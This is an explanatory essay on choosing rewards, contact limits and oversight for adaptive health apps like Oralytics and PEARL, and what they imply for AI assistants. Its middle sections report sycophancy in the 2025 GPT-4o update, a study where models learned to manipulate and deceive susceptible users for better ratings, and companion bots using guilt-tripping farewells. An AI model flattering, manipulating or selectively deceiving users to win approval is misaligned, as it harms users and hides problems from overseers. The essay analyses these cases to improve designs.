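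The algorithm received people's reports of recent cannabis use, but only as information for choosing when to send a message. Rewarding lower use directly would have been a problem because the reports are missing whenever someone skips a check-in, and people may be more likely to skip one after a bad week. *reBandit* (2024), which presents the algorithm behind MiWaves, gives another reason for rewarding engagement: researchers need people to engage so that they can assess the intervention after the study. That is reasonable in a pilot, but it means the reward partly served the researchers' need for data, which is different from the participants' wish to use less cannabis.

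The assumption is plausible, but evidence from a different cannabis app does not support it. In *Correlates of Engagement and Associations With Outcomes*, Mahroug, Lachance-Touchette and colleagues (2026) analyzed a trial of CHAMPS, an app with six short modules for young people who have had a first episode of psychosis. They tested whether completing a certain number of modules predicted fewer days of cannabis use, fewer cannabis problems or safer habits, and found no statistically significant link at any threshold. Only 46 people in the analysis had the app, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the raw averages suggested some improvement with more modules.

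Even a clear link would have been hard to interpret, because the people who completed most of CHAMPS had more social support and more education to begin with, and either could help someone change their habits with or without an app. A better test would use MiWaves's existing randomization to check whether people reported less cannabis use after a message than after no message. Researchers would still have to account for the missing check-ins.

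In *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe a design for HeartSteps that rewards the algorithm for people's answers to a daily survey about their commitment to being active, rather than for behavior that is easy to count. Commitment might last after the app is gone, even if steps that depend on reminders don't. But people can report commitment without acting on it, or because they think the researchers want to hear it.

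The survey also makes it harder for the algorithm to learn, because the app decides five times a day whether to suggest a walk, and all five decisions share one reward in the evening. If someone feels more committed after a day with three suggestions, the algorithm has to estimate which of them helped. Gao and colleagues use the step count in the half hour after each decision as a clue. They tested the method in simulation, so it is still unclear how well it works with people.

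### Testing a reward before anyone receives a prompt

Researchers can't freely change the reward once a trial has begun, because that would put the trial's validity at risk. The Oralytics team therefore tested its choices beforehand, using the predictability, computability and stability framework. Statisticians developed the framework for prediction, and *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* adapts it to algorithms that act on people.

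Predictability becomes personalization, meaning how well the algorithm does for each user. One measure is the average reward across all users. Another is the 25th percentile of users' averages, which shows how the worst-off quarter are doing. An algorithm that added 20 seconds of brushing for people who already brush well and cut 5 seconds for those who brush badly could raise the overall average while lowering the 25th percentile.

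Computability covers practical limits. Data on the outcome that researchers most want to reward may reach the server too late or too unreliably for the algorithm to learn from, in which case they have to reward a different outcome. Stability concerns whether the algorithm still works when people behave differently from what the team expected, for example if they tire of the prompts or two people in the same situation respond in opposite ways.

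Trella and colleagues used simulation to set the size of the penalty in the reward. They built artificial users from an earlier study's brushing records, which covered 13 people and 2,188 brushing opportunities. Nobody in that study had received any messages, so the team had to assume how people would respond to messages and how quickly they would tire of them. They then ran the algorithm with many penalty sizes and compared the total brushing quality each produced.

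Testing on artificial users is a sensible way to find a reward that fails to improve the outcome it targets. It can't show whether that outcome is the right one to target, because the artificial users had brushing times but no simulated dental health. The results also depend on guesses about how real people react to prompts, which is what a trial is meant to find out.

Zhao also recommends varying the definition of the reward to check whether the algorithm behaves very differently. If it does, there is a problem with the definition, and researchers shouldn't simply pick the version that scores best. In PEARL, for example, the researchers could have replayed the data with raw steps in place of relative ones and compared the nudges the algorithm chose under each definition.

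### What goes wrong when an algorithm optimizes a proxy

A proxy can be a good measure until someone optimizes it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Patients who leave the hospital sooner have often recovered faster, so length of stay is a fair indicator of good care. But Zhao points out that an algorithm rewarded for short stays may recommend discharging people too early. Similarly, an algorithm rewarded for getting patients to take their medicine earns that reward whether or not the medicine helps them. Both algorithms do what they are rewarded for, but the reward leaves out whether patients get better.

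How much harm a loose proxy does depends on what actions the system can take. MiWaves used engagement as a loose proxy, but it had few ways to raise engagement against participants' interests. An assistant with the same reward could learn to flatter people, worry them or leave every answer slightly unfinished.

Consumer technology companies often openly reward their systems for engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from Pinterest, is structured much like a health trial, but its long-term outcome benefits the company. The near-term measures include saves, downloads and total time spent, and the long-term ones are the numbers of daily, weekly and monthly users. Growth in these numbers may benefit users too, but the measures can't distinguish someone who found a good recipe from someone who stayed up an hour later than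 they meant to.

For assistants, users' ratings are a more common proxy than time spent, and they are a good guide to some things. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's reasoning time because users preferred faster responses, according to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Users can judge speed better than they can judge whether the faster answers are less accurate, or whether a reassuring answer was good for them.

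### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it very sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the update also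 changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the thumbs data may not be the only cause.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests, and most of the results were good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the other results were good and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the model. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began to restore the previous version.

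The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to please users was bound to do well on the test. The expert testers were the most independent check available, and the company overruled them.

PEARL's participants could also rate each nudge thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google used these ratings as information about the person, but it rewarded the algorithm for steps and judged the trial by average steps in the second month. In that trial, approval and results happened to agree. People gave the best ratings to nudges about their ability to be active, and the algorithm sent more of those than random choice would have. A company has to measure approval and benefit separately to find out whether they agree.

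OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The promise to block releases is more important. Long-term satisfaction is harder to win through flattery, which users may tire of after a few months, but Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her diet, could stay satisfied for years.

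Platformer, a technology news site, reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic also reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 trying to raise engagement again without bringing back the sycophancy. If that is right, the company had a financial reason to prefer the behavior it had just removed.

### Experiments on training for approval

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a more extreme version of this failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with nearly everyone else, so the manipulation would barely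 show up in an average over all users. The models were small by current standards and the users were other language models, so the experiment is now mainly useful as an early demonstration of what this kind of training can produce.

Later work found similar incentives. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In their social media task, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. Ratings and return visits can therefore both reward sycophancy, so a company that checks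 one against the other may miss the problem.

### Time spent and well-being

In the best-known trial of heavy chatbot use, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

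People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers randomized the kind of chatbot and the topic but not the time spent, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot. But a company that rewards its system for time spent has to assume that more time indicates more benefit, and on these measures more time went with worse outcomes.

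In the randomized comparisons, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Anyone combining these results into one well-being score would have to decide how heavily to weigh loneliness against dependence. As with PEARL's formula, that choice would favor some people over others.

### What developers have promised about engagement

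Two of the largest AI developers have published rules against designing for engagement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has a section called "No other objectives" that forbids the assistant to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". Neither users nor outside developers can override this section. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the assistant should explain that the free plan may well be enough.

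That version of the section, from October 2025, doesn't mention time spent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) goes further and describes the section as a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update to the Model Spec doesn't mention this rule. Another section, added in October 2025, discourages behavior that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

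Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they add "real positive value" to our lives, not out of compulsion.

These are better goals than time spent, but they are hard to check from outside. OpenAI has to decide which time on the site is "non-beneficial", and it has not published a measure for that. OpenAI also says the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. An assistant with no goal of raising revenue may still behave in ways that raise it, because the company kept the versions that users came back to.

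Some of those habits are easy to spot. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which prompt users to send another message without adding anything to the answer. The company didn't explain how the model had learned to use them.

### If an assistant has no single right outcome

A defender of approval ratings could reply that assistants have no equivalent of brushing, because the same product helps people with tax returns, breakups and computer code, and no single outcome fits them all. Approval applies to every task and leaves the judgment to users. This is a serious objection to copying the health trials directly, but there are several ways to choose a better outcome without finding one that fits every conversation.

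For some uses, the user can name the goal. Someone who asks an assistant to help them drink less over the next three months has supplied a distal outcome, and they can agree with the assistant on a proximal one, such as the number of drinks each week. The assistant can then judge its evening messages by whether that number falls, regardless of whether the user enjoyed them. This would suit features that follow a goal across many conversations. It wouldn't help with a one-off question about a tax form, where the aim is simply a correct answer. It also wouldn't be safe for every goal, since someone with an eating disorder might ask for help to eat less.

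Developers can also rule out some rewards without agreeing on the right one. Time spent is the clearest candidate, because an hour with an assistant may mean that it solved a hard problem or failed to solve an easy one. Such a rule should be an outright ban, not a penalty. Zhao argues that firm clinical limits shouldn't be encoded only as large negative rewards, because an algorithm can violate them if it gains enough elsewhere. A small bonus for return visits would have the same problem, even if a company promised to keep it in proportion.

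The ban would also have to cover the choice between finished models, or the company would still be selecting for time spent. Companies have legitimate reasons to look at usage, since a sudden drop may mean something has broken. They could use this data to find faults but not to choose which model to release.

The remaining option is to measure well-being and use it as a check. A company could ask a random sample of users about their sleep, loneliness and dependence on the assistant over several months, and compare those who had the new model with those who kept the old one. It should not train the model on the answers, because a model rewarded for reports of well-being might learn, as Alice's assistant did, to make people say they are fine.

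The check needs to include enough people and run long enough to detect harm from heavy use, which might take months to appear and affect only a few people. It also needs a rule for what happens when the result is bad. OpenAI's testers had doubts in April 2025, but nothing obliged the company to act on them. If a company always released whichever model scored highest on well-being, the score would gradually become another target to optimize. The company could avoid this by setting a minimum score in advance, rejecting any model that falls below it, and ignoring differences among the models that pass.

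## Limits on what the system sends and how often

An algorithm with a well-chosen reward can still wear people out. Oralytics, for example, could have rewarded the right kind of brushing and still sent so many prompts that people stopped reading them. Researchers therefore limit how often a system may contact people and what it may send them, and each kind of limit guards against a different problem.

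### Burden, habituation and related problems

A nightly reminder to brush one's teeth can cause burden, habituation, reactance and dependence. Burden is the attention, time and effort the reminder takes and the annoyance it causes, as when it interrupts a conversation. Annoyance is only the part of the burden that people feel, and someone can lose ten minutes a day to notifications without minding. Habituation means that people stop responding to the reminder as it repeats, so by week six it may no longer get anyone to brush, even if it bothers no one. Reactance is resistance to perceived pressure, as when someone skips brushing because the phone told them to do it. Dependence occurs when the reminder works so well that the person brushes only when it arrives, and stops when the trial ends.

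Data on behavior don't easily show why people respond less to prompts over time. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list three reasons this might happen, which are habituation, burden and independence. Independence is a good outcome, since someone who now brushes well unprompted no longer needs the reminder. All three narrow the gap in brushing between prompted and unprompted evenings, but under independence unprompted brushing improves, while under habituation prompted brushing gets worse. To detect dependence, researchers have to stop the prompts for a few weeks and see whether brushing gets worse. Burden is hard to detect without asking people.

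### Caps, budgets and availability

The simplest limit is a fixed cap, such as PEARL's one nudge a day, which arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. None of the algorithm's 12 options was to send nothing, so the cap was also a minimum, and the algorithm could never learn to stop sending nudges to someone. The cap didn't cover Fitbit's usual reminders to move, charge the device and sync it.

HeartSteps set an average budget for one of its features, a message that told people to stand up or stretch. Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, give the target as 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the times when a person was sedentary (fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes). The software checked every five minutes for 12 hours. It divided the day into three blocks of 48 checks, with a budget of half a message each. Suppose it had known that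 someone would be sedentary at 20 of the checks in a block. It could then have sent a message at each of those 20 with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{20} = 0.025$$

But nobody knows in advance how long a person will sit, so an algorithm had to set the probability as the day went on.

An average daily budget like this still allows days with too many messages. If messages arrived independently at an average of 1.5 a day, a person would get none on 22% of days and four or more on about 7%. In a study of 82 participants, Meng and colleagues found that the algorithm met the budget on average but not for each person, so meeting the average does little to protect a person who gets more messages than others.

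HeartSteps also had availability rules. It sent no stand-up message to anyone who had taken more than 2,000 steps in the past two hours, had turned on a do-not-disturb setting, or had received any notification from the system in the past hour. The one-hour rule is especially useful in an app with several features, because each feature could stay within its own limit while together they send the user too many notifications.

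### What an algorithm does when it may stay silent

Unlike PEARL, DIAMANTE let its algorithm leave either of the day's two message slots empty. The algorithm left slots empty much less often than random choice did, a difference of about 48 extra messages per person over 24 weeks.

Aguilera and colleagues built the algorithm to favor whatever was likely to raise a person's steps over the next day. Its reward included no penalty for interrupting people, so even a slight expected benefit was enough to favor sending a message. The messages may have helped, and fewer than two short texts a day isn't much, so this doesn't show that the algorithm sent too many. But only the two slots limited the number. Nothing in the reward would have kept the algorithm from sending ten or twenty messages a day.

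In PEARL, the control group, which received no nudges, had the highest withdrawal rate. Lee and colleagues caution that the complete lack of messages may itself have led people to leave. Withdrawal is a crude measure of burden, since it misses people who stayed in the study but ignored the nudges or switched them off. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer messages are always better, at least for volunteers who signed up for help.

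### The cost term in Oralytics

Besides its cap of two prompts a day, Oralytics had two subtler controls. One was a recent-dose variable, which recorded recent prompts as part of the algorithm's state. The algorithm could use it to learn that a prompt does less for people who have just had many. That helps it predict tonight's brushing, but not how tonight's prompt will affect later brushing.

A system that plans ahead would weigh both effects. It would send a prompt in state $s$ only if

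$$r(s, 1) - r(s, 0) > E[V(s') \mid \text{no prompt}] - E[V(s') \mid \text{prompt}]$$

The left side is tonight's gain, the expected reward with a prompt ($1$) minus the expected reward without one ($0$). The right side is the future loss, where $V(s')$ is the total reward the system can expect from the next state, $s'$, if it acts as well as possible from then on. A contextual bandit in effect sets the right side to zero. The Oralytics team didn't expect enough data to estimate the right side, so they replaced it with a penalty based on experts' judgment.

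The penalty is the cost $C$ in the reward formula given earlier. When the algorithm sends no prompt, $C$ is zero. When it sends one,

$$C = \xi_1 \cdot 1[\bar{B} > b] \cdot 1[\bar{A} > a_1] + \xi_2 \cdot 1[\bar{A} > a_2]$$

Here $\bar{B}$ is the person's average brushing quality, in seconds, over the last 14 decision points, and $\bar{A}$ is the share of those points at which they got a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent days. Each $1[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the trial, Trella and colleagues set $b = 111$, $a_1 = 0.5$, $a_2 = 0.8$, $\xi_1 = 80$ and $\xi_2 = 40$. The penalty for a prompt is 80 points if the person already brushes well and has had prompts about half the time or more. A 40-point penalty applies to anyone who has had prompts more than about 80% of the time, and both penalties can apply at once.

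Because of the weighting, the same number of prompts can produce different values of $\bar{A}$. Suppose someone got seven prompts at the last 14 decision points. $\bar{A}$ is 0.63 if all seven came in the second half of the week and 0.37 if they all came in the first half. The table applies the trial's actual parameter values to five invented participants, each of whom would brush for five seconds longer tonight if prompted.

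| Recent brushing ($\bar{B}$) | Recent prompts ($\bar{A}$) | Cost of a prompt | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 0.37 | 0 | +5 |
| 120 seconds | 0.63 | 80 | −75 |
| 60 seconds | 0.63 | 0 | +5 |
| 60 seconds | 0.85 | 40 | −35 |
| 120 seconds | 0.85 | 120 | −115 |

Even the last participant might get a prompt, because the team kept the probability of prompting between 20% and 80% so that they could measure the prompts' effects afterward. If the algorithm had no uncertainty about the figures in the table, it would send a prompt about two times in three when the benefit was +5, and one time in five in each of the negative cases. Someone for whom prompts were useless could therefore still expect at least 28 over the 70 days, a burden that served the research more than the participant.

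The penalty also works indirectly, because the software doesn't check the thresholds before it sends a prompt. A penalized prompt lowers the algorithm's reward, and after the next weekly update the algorithm is less likely to prompt people in similar states. Its model is linear, so it can't reproduce a sudden jump at $\bar{A} = 0.5$ and instead spreads the penalty over neighboring states.

The penalty can't have applied very often. Both parts apply only when $\bar{A}$ is above 0.5, and figures from Trella and colleagues on the finished trial imply that $\bar{A}$ was at most about 0.45 three-quarters of the time.

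The evidence behind the chosen values is thin. The team first planned to set both penalties at 100. A pilot with nine people then found that those who had recently received more prompts brushed for longer, which suggested that no penalty was needed. But the pilot also suggested that prompts made people brush less. The team considered that result nonsensical, so they didn't fully trust the first finding either. They compromised on lower penalties that had done well in simulation.

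The simulations were partly circular. In the original experiments by Trella and colleagues, having no penalty always gave the worst results. But the simulated users became less responsive exactly when they crossed the thresholds that triggered the penalty, so the penalty was likely to look useful. The experiments show that the penalty helps if the experts are right about when people tire of prompts, but they don't test that assumption. In the later simulations, the best and worst penalties differed by only about one to three seconds of average brushing quality.

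Oralytics also didn't reduce contact when people lost interest. If someone didn't open the app for more than two weeks, it kept prompting them from the last schedule on their phone half the time, or about once a day. Staff texted people who hadn't opened the app for five days and called them five days later if they still hadn't. This was reasonable for participants who had agreed to ten weeks of data collection, but some of the people most likely to be fed up received extra contact.

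### Algorithms that learn when to hold back

Newer algorithms try to learn the delayed effects instead of relying on a fixed penalty. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) model the effectiveness of each kind of message separately, so that it can fall when the system sends that kind of message and recover when it doesn't.

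In an example with invented numbers, a fresh message adds 10 minutes of walking, each use cuts its effect by 20%, and each day of rest restores 20% of the lost effect. Sent every day, the message adds 10 minutes, then 8, then 6.4, and so on, for a total of about 50 minutes over 70 days. Sent every other day, it settles at about 5.6 minutes each time and adds about 207 minutes in total. An ordinary bandit would choose the daily schedule, because sending the message on any given day is slightly better than sending nothing.

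Li and colleagues tested their method on data from two micro-randomized trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder. It came closer to the best possible choices than existing methods did. They also set a minimum probability for each option, much like the 20% floor in Oralytics. They report that researchers can lower this minimum and still detect whether the messages work, which would spare participants some useless prompts.

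Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, separate the effect of being asked from the effect of doing what was asked. In a simplified form with one kind of recommendation, their model is

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + c d_t + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the person's capacity to engage on day $t$, $u_t$ is 1 if the app recommends something, $d_t$ is 1 if the person does it, and $w_t$ is random noise. A higher $x_t$ makes people more likely to follow a recommendation. If $b$ is negative, being asked is tiring in itself. If $c$ is positive, following the advice makes it easier to follow next time, as when a habit forms.

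The algorithm learns these numbers for each patient and plans around them. On simulated patients based on data from a trial about sitting at work, its losses in the worst cases were a third to a half of the next-best method's. For some patients, short-sighted methods did well enough. The model assumes that the app can observe a person's capacity every day with no missing data. In practice, that means a daily questionnaire, which adds to the burden.

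Planning ahead also creates an ethical problem, because it gives a system the incentive discussed earlier to change people in ways that increase its later rewards. A planner can calculate when to leave people alone, but a company that rewarded it for engagement could use the same mathematics to calculate how to keep them coming back. The choice of reward therefore matters more for a system that plans ahead than for a simple bandit.

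### Limits on what a message can contain

After PEARL's algorithm chose a theme, the software picked one of that theme's messages at random, partly to keep people from tiring of the same text. Behavioral experts wrote about 20 messages for each theme. Language models wrote another five to ten per theme, which the experts checked before adding them to the library of about 155. The trial shows one safe way to use a language model, which is to let it draft any number of messages but have people approve each one before it is sent.

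Checking messages in advance limits the harm they can do, but it doesn't guarantee that they fit the person. The nudges that wrongly assumed people had sidewalks nearby had been checked the same way. People gave a thumbs-up to 79% of the nudges they rated in that theme, compared with 90% for nudges about their ability to be active.

Nobody can check everything a general assistant might write, because it composes each reply on the spot. But a company could use a library of pre-checked messages to start conversations, since a reminder to go for a walk doesn't need original wording, and let the model write freely once the user answers. The drawback is that people find fixed texts less helpful, as the study by Hofer and colleagues showed.

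If a company also wants personalized openings, a second model could check each one against written rules before the system sends it. The rules might forbid appeals to guilt, false urgency and any goal the user hasn't set. This would cost little, but both models may miss the same problems. If the company also trained the assistant to pass the check, the assistant might learn to do so without becoming any less manipulative.

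Replies are harder to control than opening messages, so companies need to test how the assistant behaves when it might pressure users, such as when they cancel a reminder or try to leave. Companies could simulate thousands of these conversations and have reviewers read a sample. That would give less assurance than reading all 155 messages, but it would cover many more situations.

### When the assistant writes first

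Proactive messages are the part of an AI assistant most like a health app, and companies have limited them in similar ways. ChatGPT can send reminders that users schedule themselves. OpenAI's Pulse feature, launched in September 2025, prepares updates once a day based on a user's past chats and feedback. Like PEARL, Pulse has a daily cap, but its content is far less predictable.

Meta's limits on follow-up messages were closer to an availability rule. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that the company was training customizable chatbots to follow up with users unprompted. A bot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the bot had to stop.

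This was stricter than Oralytics in that it treated silence as a refusal. But five messages are weak evidence that someone wants to hear from a chatbot again, and the training guidelines listed user retention as one of the aims. If the limit applied to each bot separately, a user who had tried ten bots could get ten follow-ups. HeartSteps avoided that problem by counting every notification from the system toward its one-hour gap.

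### When the user writes first

Users start most conversations with assistants, so limits on unprompted messages don't affect most use. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night may never receive a notification from it. If asked about burden, they might truthfully say there is none because they enjoy the conversations, but the habit may cause them to lose sleep or stop seeing friends.

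An assistant can still affect how long such a conversation lasts, particularly when the user tries to end it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai. A language model played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion used one of six manipulative tactics. Sometimes it tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and sometimes it offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie it had just taken.

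The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactic increased engagement after the goodbye by a factor of up to 14, though the absolute increase may be small, since most people presumably do very little in a chat after saying goodbye. Some people stayed out of curiosity, and others stayed to respond because the pressure made them angry. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. People who resent pressure from a health app would probably ignore its prompts, so the algorithm would learn to send fewer, but an angry reply to a chatbot counts as engagement.

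The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticize it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A company that looked only at conversation length could miss this. The audit doesn't show that companies intended these replies. A model might pick up clingy goodbyes from fiction, or from training that rewards longer chats. De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps, not general assistants, though the teasers that OpenAI removed from GPT-5.3 Instant relied on curiosity too.

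One simple availability rule is that when a user says goodbye, the assistant should say goodbye too and add nothing designed to keep them there. A company could easily test for this without deciding how much use is too much. However, many people leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the very long ones, so the rule would apply most often in the conversations where it matters most.

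### Laws on breaks and dependence

Lawmakers have mostly tried to limit heavy use with reminders. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours of continued use that they should take a break and that it isn't human. An earlier version of the bill would also have addressed the cause of heavy use more directly, by restricting unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that part.

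New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and covers adults as well. Companies must tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The law doesn't require companies to suggest a break. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in a December 2025 draft on human-like AI. Services would have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use, and companies couldn't design them with the aim of replacing users' social lives or making users dependent. When a user asked to leave, the service couldn't obstruct them. Of these three texts, only the Chinese draft dealt directly with manipulative goodbyes.

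There is little direct evidence that reminders like these shorten conversations or reduce dependence, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A fixed message that appears every three hours is the kind of prompt people get used to, and someone who chats for two and a half hours every night would never see it. Telling people that they are talking to an AI also may not help much. In Tomaino's experiments, knowing this made people easier to persuade, though those conversations were about everyday choices, not companionship.

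Companies could test the effects of these reminders with a micro-randomized trial. The state laws set only the longest permitted gap between reminders, so a company could recruit adult volunteers and randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders within that limit. It could then check whether people end the conversation sooner, and whether they sleep longer or come back ten minutes later.

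## Oversight before, during and after a trial

A cap on prompts protects people only if someone checks that the software keeps to it. In the health trials, checking starts before anyone enrolls and continues after the last participant leaves. Ethics boards and public registries provide some outside oversight, but the team that built the system does most of the daily checking.

### Before the first prompt

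UCLA's IRB approved the Oralytics protocol and consent procedures, and the trial's public registry entry appeared on November 22, 2022, ten months before the trial began. Registration means publishing the plan before there are results, so that researchers can't measure many outcomes and then present the most flattering one as their original target. The entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, gives the main outcome as a score for how well people follow advice to brush twice a day, for two minutes, in all four quarters of the mouth.

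An entry also lets outsiders notice changes. This one required participants to have at least 18 teeth, but the team's 2026 paper gives the minimum as 16. The difference is probably harmless, but nobody outside the team could have spotted it without the entry.

An algorithm that changes every week can still follow a plan fixed in advance. The Oralytics team fixed everything except the numbers the algorithm learned. The algorithm updated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its weights on Sundays, while the reward formula, the update schedule and the 20–80% range for the chance of a prompt stayed the same. Trella and colleagues argue that a registered trial needs an algorithm that runs without improvised changes, because otherwise other scientists can't tell what participants received. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* calls such design decisions a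 "one-way door".

Testing therefore has to come before the trial. After the simulations, Oralytics staff tried the system themselves, and then nine participants used it for 35 days. The MiWaves team ran two test phases with five to ten people each. Tests this small can reveal broken software, but a harm that affects one person in a hundred has only about a 9% chance of showing up among nine people. Small tests also miss faults that depend on the number of users. One fault in the main Oralytics trial appeared only after enough people had joined for the software to exceed a limit on data requests.

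### PEARL's approval and registration

Advarra, an independent IRB that reviews studies for a fee, approved PEARL on April 7, 2023, before the first participants joined in February 2024. Lee and colleagues report that changes to the protocol also needed the board's approval, unless they were necessary to remove an immediate hazard. Google retrained the algorithm weekly for about six months and checked each new version on data it had held back from training. If the board treated retraining as part of the protocol, its approval covered about two dozen versions it had not seen.

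Registration was less orderly. Lee and colleagues say they registered PEARL retrospectively with ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, but they don't say when. Tundra Space's copy of the entry, *Evaluating PEARL*, lists Fitbit LLC as the sponsor and August 2026 as the latest update, two years after data collection ended. Google's researchers also filed a protocol, *Evaluating PEARL* (Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2024), with OSF Registries, another public archive of research plans. Google's page for the protocol gives only the year, so they may have filed it before or after the first participant enrolled.

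The timing matters because PEARL's paper contradicts itself about whether the comparison between the RL and control groups was prespecified. An entry dated before the trial could settle the question, unlike one written after the researchers had seen the data.

Neither trial seems to have had a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping a trial. For Oralytics, mayo.trials.co, which copies registry entries, lists "No" for a committee as of October 2022, though the team could have added one later. Lee and colleagues mention no committee for PEARL. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded Oralytics, requires a monitoring plan for every trial but usually not a committee for a low-risk one. That is reasonable for toothbrushing reminders, but it means probably nobody outside the team was watching the results while the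 trial was running.

### Watching the algorithm while it runs

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "algorithm fidelity" for the algorithm's two duties, to safeguard participants and to keep the data useful for later analysis. In practice, people have to carry out both. Before the trial starts, the team sorts possible faults by severity so that staff know which ones can wait.

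| Severity | What is at risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the value of the data | Far too many prompts in a week | Fix immediately |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or choose | Latest brushing data unavailable | Fix soon |
| Green | The later analysis | A repair that nobody wrote down | Document it |

A fallback method is a procedure chosen in advance that takes over when something breaks. If an Oralytics phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one it had received. If the software couldn't build a schedule, it gave each decision point a 50% chance of a prompt. If data arrived damaged, the software stored them but didn't use them to update the algorithm. MiWaves also switched to a 50% chance when its algorithm failed, and kept its previous decision rules when an update failed.

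These fallbacks keep sending prompts because the researchers wanted everyone to get some support even when the algorithm was down. If a system's messages could do harm at the wrong time, sending nothing would be the safer fallback.

Both teams also set alerts for too many or too few prompts. Oralytics flagged anyone who had received a prompt at all 14 decision points in the past week, or at none. MiWaves flagged anyone who had received a prompt at more than 80% of them (12 or more of the 14), with a matching threshold for too few. It also checked whether more than 80% of participants had received a prompt at the same decision point.

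Participants will sometimes cross such thresholds by chance. With a steady 50% chance of a prompt, a MiWaves participant would cross one of the two weekly thresholds in about 1.3% of weeks, and in more weeks at any other steady probability. Among 122 people over four weeks, we should expect at least six alerts even if the system works perfectly. Trella and colleagues report detecting no unreasonable number of prompts in either trial. They may have counted only real faults, but if the MiWaves alert never went off, it may not have worked as described.

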